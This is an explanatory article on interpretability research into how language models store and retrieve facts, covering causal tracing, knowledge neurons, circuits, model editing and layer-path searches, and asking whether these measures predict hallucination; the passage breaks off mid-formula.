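# How factual knowledge is distributed inside language models, and whether that distribution predicts hallucination

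## How does a language model produce a fact, and what counts as a hallucination?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Training on very large collections of writing sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. When someone asks a model for a fact without giving it a search tool or document, the answer has to come from the weights. The answer is often right, but sometimes it is fluent and false, and is then usually called a hallucination.

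Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside language models, have tried to find which parts of a model produce a given fact. Some also claim that the number of parts a fact needs, or how much it shares them with other facts, predicts whether the model will get it right. Judging that claim requires understanding how a model produces a word and deciding which wrong answers count as hallucinations.

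### From the prompt to the predicted word

The usual unit of study is the factual association, which links a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses this as its running example. The prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the correct next word is "German".

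The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the study). Each layer adds to a vector and does not replace it. If *x* is the vector at one token position as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves the layer is

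*x* + *a* + *m*

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads, computed from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, and *m* is the output of the MLP layer, computed from *x* + *a* at this position alone. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the vector and adds a fixed pattern to it in proportion to that number.

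Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes it as a communication channel that all the components share, so a head in an early layer can add information that a component many layers later uses. A fact could therefore depend on layers 4 and 8 but on none of the layers between them. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares the stream to a bank of sliders, one for each property of the token, which heads and MLP layers push up or down.

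For the Merkel prompt, Hochman and colleagues summarise earlier research as a three-stage process. Attention heads in the early layers combine the pieces of the name at its last token, so this position represents the whole person. MLP layers, mostly early ones, then add the person's attributes at the same position, which would include her language. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, "is", where attention heads retrieve the matching attribute from the name's position. The model then uses the vector at "is" to score every token in its vocabulary, and "German" scores highest.

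The order of these steps matters because a head in layer 3 can draw only on what earlier positions hold at layer 3 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). If an attribute appears at the name's position after the layers whose heads would have fetched it, it can't affect the answer, even though the weights contain it. The three-stage account is also a simplification, and it takes experiments that locate facts to determine how many layers one fact needs.

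The procedure always produces a word. A database with no entry for Merkel returns nothing, but a language model still ranks its entire vocabulary. Unless training has made "I don't know" a likely continuation, the top-ranked token will be the name of some language.

### Which wrong answers count

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning as the technology changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for statements that the source document did not support, even true ones. The term later came to cover false statements about the world in general. These senses can conflict. Suppose a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is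 fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, because it contradicts the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

Liu and colleagues propose an explicit standard, under which an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in a stated reference world. The standard must also state which source prevails when sources disagree. When the reference is the real world and the prompt contains no document, such an output is a factual hallucination, a fluent answer that states something false about the world. One of their examples is an answer that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won.

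Such an error can have several causes. The model may never have stored the fact in its weights during training, it may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it in response to the question, or it may contradict a document in the prompt that states the fact. How facts are distributed in the weights bears on the first two causes. The third is mainly a matter of how the model handles the text in its prompt.

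Telling a missing fact from a failed retrieval is hard, since both produce the same wrong answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated them using only the models' answers, testing 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They showed a model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the missing name or date, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed at its end. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the graded attempts on either task were correct, and as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four separate questions, two of which reversed the fact and asked for its subject. By these standards, the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Letting the models write out their reasoning before answering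 cut the failures to 11–12%.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because succeeding on one of two tasks is much easier than succeeding on four of four. But the definitions don't explain why the gap is larger for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of those facts and 99.5% of facts from popular pages. Among the encoded facts, direct recall was 63.3% for rarely visited pages and 84.6% for popular ones.

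The share of facts that Gemma 3 models failed to encode fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Researchers can examine the internals only of models whose weights they have, and they mostly study small ones. An internal measure that separates right from wrong answers in a small model may therefore only distinguish facts the model encoded from facts it didn't.

A model can also retrieve a fact for one question and fail to retrieve it for another. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists, each followed by one decisive fact that rules out one of the pair. In a simplified example, the description is of a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Across eight configurations of GPT, Claude,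 Gemini and DeepSeek models, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models also answered a separate question about the decisive fact for each scientist. In 36–80% of the errors, depending on the configuration, both answers were correct; both were wrong in at most 5.5%. Most of the errors were therefore not cases of complete ignorance. The evidence is behavioural, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not show what went wrong inside the models.

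The number of hallucinations a study finds depends on how it defines them. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in their titles. Of these papers, 40% defined a hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible one, 21% as output unfaithful to a given text, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

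Kim and colleagues then showed how the choice affects hallucination counts. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answer trivia and other short factual questions. For each question a model got wrong, they tried rewordings, different instructions and different sampling settings. They labelled the error a semantic illusion if any variation produced the correct answer, expressed uncertainty if none did but at least one drew an admission of uncertainty, and a confabulation if the model stayed wrong and confident throughout. They count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. The table gives the share of wrongly answered questions that count as hallucinations under different rules, with ten rewordings per question.

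| Rule for counting | Instructions ask only for an answer | One instruction also permits "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 100% | 100% |
| Confident error (semantic illusions and confabulations) | 98% | 68% |
| Confident error that no variation corrects (confabulations only) | 36% | 4% |

The count would be zero if a hallucination had to be unfaithful to a given text, because these questions came with no text.

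A single "I don't know" under any variation removes a question from the count, even if the original answer was confident and false, so the fall from 98% to 68% does not mean that the models became more honest about the original questions. The label "semantic illusion" is also generous to the models. For the typical question in that group, only 17% of the rewordings (Gemma) or 13% (Llama) produced the correct answer, and a few of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Predictors fitted to different sets of labels therefore predict different things, even when both papers call the target hallucination.

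### Spread, redundancy and entanglement

Terms for what happens inside the model are also used inconsistently. Hochman and colleagues call factual knowledge "distributed" both because one fact needs several layers and because a second set of layers can often produce the same fact. "Entanglement" usually refers to what facts share with one another, but *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures it between pairs of tasks.

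An invented network with six neurons and three facts is enough to show how spread, redundancy and entanglement differ. Spread is the number of components a fact needs. Redundancy means that more than one set of components can produce the fact on its own. Entanglement is how much the components that serve one fact also serve others.

| Fact | Neurons that produce it | Spread | Redundancy | Entanglement |
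|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel, mother tongue, German | 1, 2 and 3 together | 3 | none | shares neuron 3 with the yen |
| Japan, currency, yen | 3 and 6 together | 2 | none | shares neuron 3 with Merkel |
| France, capital, Paris | 4 alone, or 5 alone | 1 | two sets | none |

Switching off neuron 3 removes two facts. Switching off neuron 4 changes nothing because neuron 5 still produces Paris, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neuron 4 has nothing to do with France. Counting the neurons active during the Paris prompt would give a spread of two, even though the fact needs only one.

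The model loses the Merkel fact if any one of its three neurons fails, but it can still produce the Paris fact if either one of that fact's neurons fails. A paper could call both facts "distributed" because each involves more than one neuron, but in this network spread makes errors more likely and redundancy makes them less likely. Entanglement adds the separate risk that changing neuron 3 to alter the yen answer will damage the German answer.

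### Patching, ablation and probes

Real networks don't come with such a table, so researchers have to infer its entries by experiment. One method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines as overwriting some of the activity in one run of the model with activity saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. For the Merkel prompt, the other input can be "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". If inserting activity from the Gates run at the name's position in one layer changes "German" to "English", the answer depended on what that layer carried there. If the answer stays "German", either that layer was not needed or another route through the network compensated for the change.

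Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher switches a component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model still gives the answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats masking neurons or whole attention heads as a form of zero ablation. Redundancy is a persistent problem because other components can still produce the answer, as with neuron 4.

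A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict something from the model's internal activity, such as whether the answer will be correct, without changing the model's computation. (Hu and colleagues use "probe" in a different sense, for their follow-up questions.) A probe that predicts correctness successfully shows that the activity contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information or that the activity the probe detects causes the error.

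In activation patching, the choice of metric and of the method for corrupting the prompt can lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between patching and tools that find correlations, but it goes too far in crediting patching with "definitive causal claims".

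### Held-out data and AUROC

Researchers commonly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to score how well an internal measure predicts hallucination. Suppose a probe gives each answer a number, with higher numbers meaning that a hallucination is more likely. Three wrong answers receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one, and the wrong answer has the higher number in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher number, here 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random numbers score 0.5 on average.

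Six answers are far too few to test a probe. Three wrong and three correct answers can be ranked in 20 orders, and two of those score 8/9 or better, so a probe that ranked answers at random would do this well one time in ten.

The answers must also be held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to fit the probe. A probe that takes the activity of thousands of neurons as input has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can almost always perfectly separate the six answers it was fitted to, even if a coin toss decided their labels. Its AUROC on those six would be 1.0, but that would not show that it could classify new answers. Testing on held-out examples guards against this, although how well depends on how the researcher divides the data.

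Published values can be much lower than the one in the example. Hu and colleagues tested six detectors on their scientist questions. The detectors relied on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B or on signs of uncertainty in its answers, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.528 to 0.657. A checker given the two scientists' full profiles to compare reached 0.987.

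## Is a fact held in one part of the model or in many?

The first attempts to find facts inside language models, between 2021 and 2023, pointed to a few neurons or a band of neighbouring layers. Later experiments found that a fact usually needs several layers and that a model can often produce it by more than one route. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies count different units and test differently whether a unit matters.

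### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons in each, or about 37,000 altogether. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", the researchers raised one neuron's activity in 20 steps from zero to its normal value *w* and added up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded along the way. The neuron's score is

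*w* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*w*) dα = *P*(*w*) − *P*(0)

where *P*(α*w*) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activity is α*w*. As defined, the score is therefore the probability that the answer loses when that neuron alone goes to zero.

The researchers kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. From these, they kept only the neurons shared by most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to discard any that respond only to wording. Each fact had an average of 4.13 remaining "knowledge neurons". The fact about Dublin had two, in different layers. Pairs of facts shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons when they had the same relation and 0.09 when they had different relations.

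When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons in BERT to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average. Doubling those neurons' activity raised it by 31%, while zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered it by just 1.5%. The knowledge neurons influence the answer, but more than two-thirds of its probability remains without them, so other parts of BERT must contribute too.

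For each relation, Dai and colleagues adjusted the proportion of prompts that had to share a neuron until the average count fell between two and five. A different target would have given a different average, so their figure of 4.13 neurons also doesn't measure how widely a fact is spread.

### Causal tracing

The best-known case for localised facts comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle", the runs are:

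1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every layer and token position.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one layer and one position, and let the model compute everything after it.

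The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much the restored vector matters. Repeating the third run for each layer and position maps where the information about the fact lies.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, regained 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of MLP layers at that token regained at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also raised the probability, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from them.

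The vector at layer 15 is a running total, so restoring it also restores whatever earlier layers added. To test whether the MLP layers mattered, Meng and colleagues kept the MLP outputs at the name fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. The middle MLP layers were therefore adding something to the name's vector that was necessary for the answer.

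Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Even this account does not confine a fact to one layer, since the outputs of several layers accumulate before attention copies them. But they also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

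*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated causal tracing on four newer models. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write from left to right, as GPT-2 does. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. In all four, the early site was again at the last token of the subject's name, mainly in the MLP layers of the early-to-middle part of the model. It was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models, even for facts to which both kinds of model gave similar probabilities. Switching off MLP layers pointed to the same region, so the finding does not depend on GPT-2 or on the noise used in tracing.

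These maps locate a region. Park and Jo note that restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer has little effect because each layer contributes only a little, so they follow Meng and colleagues in restoring a window of neighbouring layers. A method that must restore several layers at once to produce a visible effect can't show that one of them holds the fact.

### How the three stages were found

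In the three-stage account of the Merkel prompt, the model enriches the name, passes the relation to the last token and then extracts the answer. This account rests largely on experiments by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The experiments used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and about 1,200 that GPT-J answered correctly.

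Attention knockout stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier positions in a band of layers. Blocking the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

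Geva and colleagues then examined what the name's vector contains at each layer by converting it into a ranking of the vocabulary, as if it had come from the final layer. For the American football player Joe Montana, the highest-ranked tokens in layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". They measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share came close to 50% in the upper layers. Before the first layer, even the best of the name's tokens averaged 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J. Most of the increase came from the early MLP layers.

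In the last stage, attention heads in the upper layers extracted the answer from the name's vector in about 70% of predictions. The weights of these heads often encoded links between subjects and attributes too, so recall can depend both on the MLP layers that enrich the name and on attention heads many layers later.

### Circuits and added contributions

Tracing one layer or position at a time can't show how components work together. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, represented the model as a graph in which the nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. An edge connects two nodes if the later one receives the output of the earlier one through the residual stream. The researchers went through the edges one by one, set what each carried to zero, and calculated

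*S* = log *P*(answer) − log *P*(answer without the edge)

If *S* fell below a chosen threshold, they deleted the edge for good. The edges that remained formed what they call a knowledge circuit.

Researchers tested 14 types of knowledge in GPT-2 Medium, including native languages and the countries of landmarks. For each type, they built a circuit, which is a subset of the connections between the model's components. The circuits had between 92 and 573 connections, less than a tenth of the total. On the examples used to build them, the circuits alone ranked the correct answer among the top ten tokens 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On new examples, the circuits did so 47% of the time and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

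The results behind those averages vary widely by type of fact. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the full model ranked the correct answer in its top ten for 93% of new examples, while the circuit did so for only 13%. The deleted edges evidently mattered there, even though each one had seemed dispensable when the researchers cut it. For capital cities, the circuit was perfect on the examples used to build it, but both it and the full model failed on every new one.

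Yao and colleagues traced one fact in detail, that the official language of France is French. A head in layer 14 detects the relation and adds words such as "language", while another head in the same layer brings information from "France" to the last token, where it already makes "French" more likely. The MLP in layer 17 combines the two, and "French" becomes the top-ranked token. Heads in layers 18 and 20 then raise its probability further. The degree of spread also depends on the model, since the answer emerged gradually over many layers in GPT-2 but within a few layers in TinyLlama.

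In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) explain why a model might use so many parts for one answer. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B and prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". The model's final vector is the sum of all its components' outputs, and each token's score is approximately a linear function of that vector. This lets a researcher split the score of "Italy" into one contribution from each head or MLP layer, and then split each head's contribution by the words it drew on.

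They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads draw on the name and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this even when the question concerns something else, so one such head adds "basketball" to the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads draw on the words for the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
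- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the last token raise the scores of many countries without favouring the correct one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject heads add two points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add two points each to "Italy" and "Spain". Each group alone produces a tie, but together they give "Italy" four points and "Rome" and "Spain" two each. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a test for divisibility by six that gives a number one point if it is even and one if it is divisible by three, then requires more than 1.5 points to pass.

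When recall is additive, whether a fact "needs" a component depends on the test. Removing one of several subject heads would shrink Italy's lead, so a test that measures probability would count the head as needed. A test that checks only whether the top answer changes would not count it if Italy still came first. Dai and colleagues' suppression experiment measured probability. The evidence for additive recall is limited, because the facts came from a small handwritten set and the researchers counted a fact as correctly recalled if the answer ranked anywhere in the top ten.

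### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues supported their localised account by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix *W* of an MLP layer as a lookup table in which a key vector *k*, representing the subject, produces a value vector *v* containing its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", then make a small change Δ to the matrix so that

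(*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*\*

with as little disturbance as possible to other keys. On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. It was natural to conclude that the edit worked because the fact had been in that layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this conclusion fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, measured the causal tracing effect at different layers, and used ROME to edit the facts at nine layers in turn. If an edit works because it changes the place where the fact is stored, it should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing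 success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The regression is a less severe test than it sounds, because there was little variation for tracing to explain. Edits achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last. But this high success rate is also a problem for the localised account. If an edit works at nearly any layer, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the original fact was there. Hase and colleagues also found the mismatch with other editing methods, models and datasets. In one task, designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing helped predict success on this task, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

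The circuits that Yao and colleagues found suggest how an edit can succeed without replacing the stored fact. In one example, they used ROME to make GPT-2 answer "Intel". Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 copied the word "controller" from the subject's position; afterwards, it copied "Intel". The edit had sent a new signal along an existing route, and the old information may have stayed where it was. In 2026, Park and Jo also found that the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the region that tracing identified, so they chose the layers by testing.

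Editing a fact in one place also fails to change every use of it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL with ROME and then asked questions that combined an edited fact with others, such as who is the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. The model answered 61.5% of direct questions about the edits correctly but only 12.5% of the combined ones. In one case they examined closely in GPT-2 Large, the model used many components in the middle and late layers for the combined question that it did not use for the direct one. Changing weights throughout the circuit for a combined question instead raised GPT-2 XL's scores to 73.9% on direct questions and 49.0% on combined ones.

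A model could fail to combine facts because it reasons poorly or because it stores a second copy of a fact, so such failures are only indirect evidence that a fact is held in more than one part of the model. They do fit the conclusion of *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that different ways of asking for the same fact rely on partly different parameters.

### Minimal computation paths

None of these studies measures how many layers a single fact needs. In June 2026, Hochman and colleagues tried to measure this by searching for a minimal attribute-computation path, which is a sequence of layers that processes the subject's name well enough for the model to answer correctly, but no longer does so if any layer is removed. A fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths, so the path found may not be the shortest. The search has three parts, which the Merkel prompt illustrates.

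It first finds the layer where the path can end. An operation called *lock* copies the name's vectors from the output of one layer into every later layer, so the later layers can't change them. The other tokens are processed as normal and can still draw on the locked name. If the researchers lock "Angela Merkel" too early, the model continues with something generic, such as "The". Layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the model still produces "German" after the name is locked, so no later layer needs to process the name.

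A second operation, *isolate*, tests whether the model needs all the layers before that point. It uses a counterfactual prompt, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which has a different answer but a name of the same type and length. To test layers 4 and 8, for example, the researchers feed the unprocessed vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 into layer 8. At the other layers before layer 8, they fill the name's position with vectors from the Gates run, so later tokens that draw on the name at those layers receive information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to produce that answer.

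The researchers can't test every combination of layers, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional layer. They use a greedy search, which makes the longest possible jump at each step:

1. Starting from the unprocessed name, they look for the highest layer, up to layer 9, that can receive it directly. A jump to layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English". The highest layer that works is layer 4.
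2. Starting from the output of layer 4, they search again, and the furthest successful jump is to layer 8.
3. They then lock the output of layer 8. If this produces "German", the path is complete; if it does not, layer 9 is the only one left to add.

Each jump has to preserve "German" both when the later layers process the name normally and when the researchers lock it at layer 9.

For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, Hochman and colleagues applied the procedure to 2,000 prompts that the model had answered correctly with a single token. The "primary" columns below describe the paths found this way. The "alternative" columns describe the paths found by a second search, which allowed paths to end at any layer up to the last.

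| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Mean position of the last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Mean skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The path lengths include the initial embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, so a typical path contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. This is evidence against a single storage layer for most of the facts. The result is still compatible with causal tracing, because the primary paths end in the early-to-middle layers, where tracing also finds its early site.

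The paper's title describes the process as "non-contiguous", which fits Qwen better than Llama. Paths skipped at least one layer in 78.6% of Qwen's cases but only 33.1% of Llama's. In the rest of Llama's cases, the name went through every layer from the first to the end of the path.

These lengths measure only part of the spread, because they count the layers that process the name and leave out the last token, where attention heads extract the answer. Layers are also large, so a path through five of them could depend on five neurons or on many thousands. Path length also varied with the relation. Questions about continents sometimes needed fewer layers than questions about headquarters, but the order of the relations differed between the two models. A predictor based on path length could therefore distinguish types of question instead of right and wrong answers.

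Hochman and colleagues next tested whether the vector at the end of a path contains everything the model needs from the name. They changed the name's vectors in four ways and recorded how often the model stopped giving the correct answer.

| Change to the name's vectors | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert counterfactual vectors after the end of the path | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
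| Copy the path's final vector into all later layers, with counterfactual vectors in all earlier ones | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Copy the final vector into the path's own layers and all later ones, with counterfactual vectors in the skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| Copy the final vector into every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The top row shows that the model still has to draw on the name after the path ends, as the extraction stage requires. The next row shows that the final vector alone is often not enough. In 44.5% of Llama's primary paths, the answer also depended on the name's vectors at earlier layers. Even copying the final vector into every layer failed in 37% of cases, so the earlier vectors seem to do something that the final one can't.

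In 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information to later tokens before the path was complete. In about 15% of all paths, the first layer had to do this, before the model could plausibly have worked out the attribute. The three stages of recall therefore overlap more than in the simple account.

### Alternative paths and backup components

The second search found a path different from the primary one for 80.1% of Llama's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. In the terms of the six-neuron example, this is evidence of redundancy. It also affects how to interpret the primary path's length, because each layer on that path is necessary for the path but may not be necessary for the model, which may be able to use another path.

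However, two paths count as different even if they differ in only one layer, so the percentages don't show how often a model has two completely separate paths to a fact. The alternative paths do tend to use deeper layers, but if both paths pass through layer 4, for example, damage to that layer can still remove the fact.

Parts of different paths can also work together. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of each primary path to the end of the corresponding alternative path, excluding combinations that reproduced an existing path. At least one combination produced the correct answer for 35.4% of Llama's prompts and 32.8% of Qwen's. On average, 2.75 combinations per prompt succeeded in Llama and 4.13 in Qwen. Some layers must therefore be interchangeable, or one layer in one path must perform the function of several in another.

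This may explain why locating a fact and editing it give different results. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds if it changes a step that the name has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not edit facts to test this idea.

The problem that neuron 4 posed for ablation in that example also occurs in real models. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier findings of backup attention heads, which take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally do the job. They also cite findings of a more general self-repair known as the hydra effect.

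The greedy search tries only the longest jumps and uses only two limits on where a path may end, so it can miss valid paths. The figures of 80.1% and 82.7% are therefore lower bounds on how often alternative paths exist. But a path that works when researchers force information through it may not be used in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the deeper paths could be unused remnants of training.

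To check whether the Gates vectors had distorted the results, they also repeated the test with the skipped layers filled by the most recent vectors from the Merkel path. The mean length of primary paths barely changed, at 5.88 in Llama and 7.92 in Qwen. Alternative paths ended deeper, with the average final layer rising from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. The length of the primary path is therefore fairly robust to the choice of vectors, but the measured location of the alternative path depends partly on the method.

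### Spread has been measured mainly for correct answers

Hochman et al., Geva et al. and Hase et al. included only prompts that the model answered correctly, because they wanted to study facts the model could recall. Their experiments therefore don't show whether hallucinated answers have longer or shorter paths, or fewer alternatives.

The path search checks only whether the model still gives its original output after an intervention, not whether that output is true. Researchers could therefore run it on a prompt that elicits a confident falsehood and find the layers that produce the false word. There may be no published study that does this and compares the result with correct answers. Yao and colleagues traced individual wrong answers and described which heads carried the wrong information, but they did not compare the sizes of the circuits.

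The closest result comes from *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which groups a model's internal activity into functional modules and measures the coupling between them. On NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, the modules for retrieving facts stayed active when the model hallucinated, but the coupling between some of them was weaker than in truthful answers. Weaker coupling doesn't show whether a wrong answer used more components than a correct one, fewer, or the same number.

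Path lengths for correct answers don't show whether recall is more or less likely to fail for facts that need more layers. Those facts have more points at which recall can fail, but Hochman and colleagues' results suggest that most facts also have an alternative path that might compensate.

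## How is the overlap between facts measured inside a model?

Path lengths and circuits describe one fact, or one type of fact, at a time. To find out whether changing the model's answer about the yen would damage its answer about Merkel's mother tongue, as in the six-neuron example, researchers have to compare facts with one another. They do this by switching off the components used for each fact and by comparing gradients, internal vectors or circuits. They built most of these measures to predict the side effects of editing or deleting a fact, so a high overlap score does not necessarily indicate a risk of hallucination.

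### Shared neurons and shared damage

The simplest measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components that two facts share by the number that serve either fact. Suppose that each of two facts uses ten neurons, and that four of the neurons are the same. Together the facts use 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different neurons, so

*J* = 4/16 = 0.25

The index ignores what the shared neurons do. Suppose an experimenter switches off all ten neurons of the first fact and measures what share of the model's accuracy on the second fact disappears. The second fact has lost four of its ten neurons, and the result depends on their role:

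- If the other six neurons can produce the answer on their own, accuracy doesn't change and the score is 0.
- If even one of the four is indispensable, the model fails every time and the score is 1.

The Jaccard index is 0.25 in both cases. It is also the same in both directions, even though damage can be one-sided. The first fact might survive the loss of the shared neurons while the second does not.

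The index also depends on how many neurons the researcher assigns to each fact. Among BERT's roughly 37,000 MLP neurons, two random sets of ten would share only 0.003 neurons on average, so finding four in common would be remarkable. Two random sets of 10,000 would share about 2,700 and have an index of about 0.16. A lenient rule for assigning neurons to a fact can therefore produce a sizeable overlap between unrelated facts.

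### Masks that isolate a fact

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, June 2026) provides the most elaborate measure of shared damage. It studies pairs of a fact and a task, where a task is a way of asking for the fact. In generation tasks, the model produces the answer, for instance by responding to an open question or filling in a blank. In discrimination tasks, it picks an option from a list or judges a statement true or false.

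They first looked for signs of separate storage in how models learn. If every task drew on the same stored fact, a model that had learned the fact through one task should be able to use it in any other task it had mastered. In symbols, a fact *f* should emerge on a task *t* no later than

max(*E*(*f*, other tasks), *E*(*t*))

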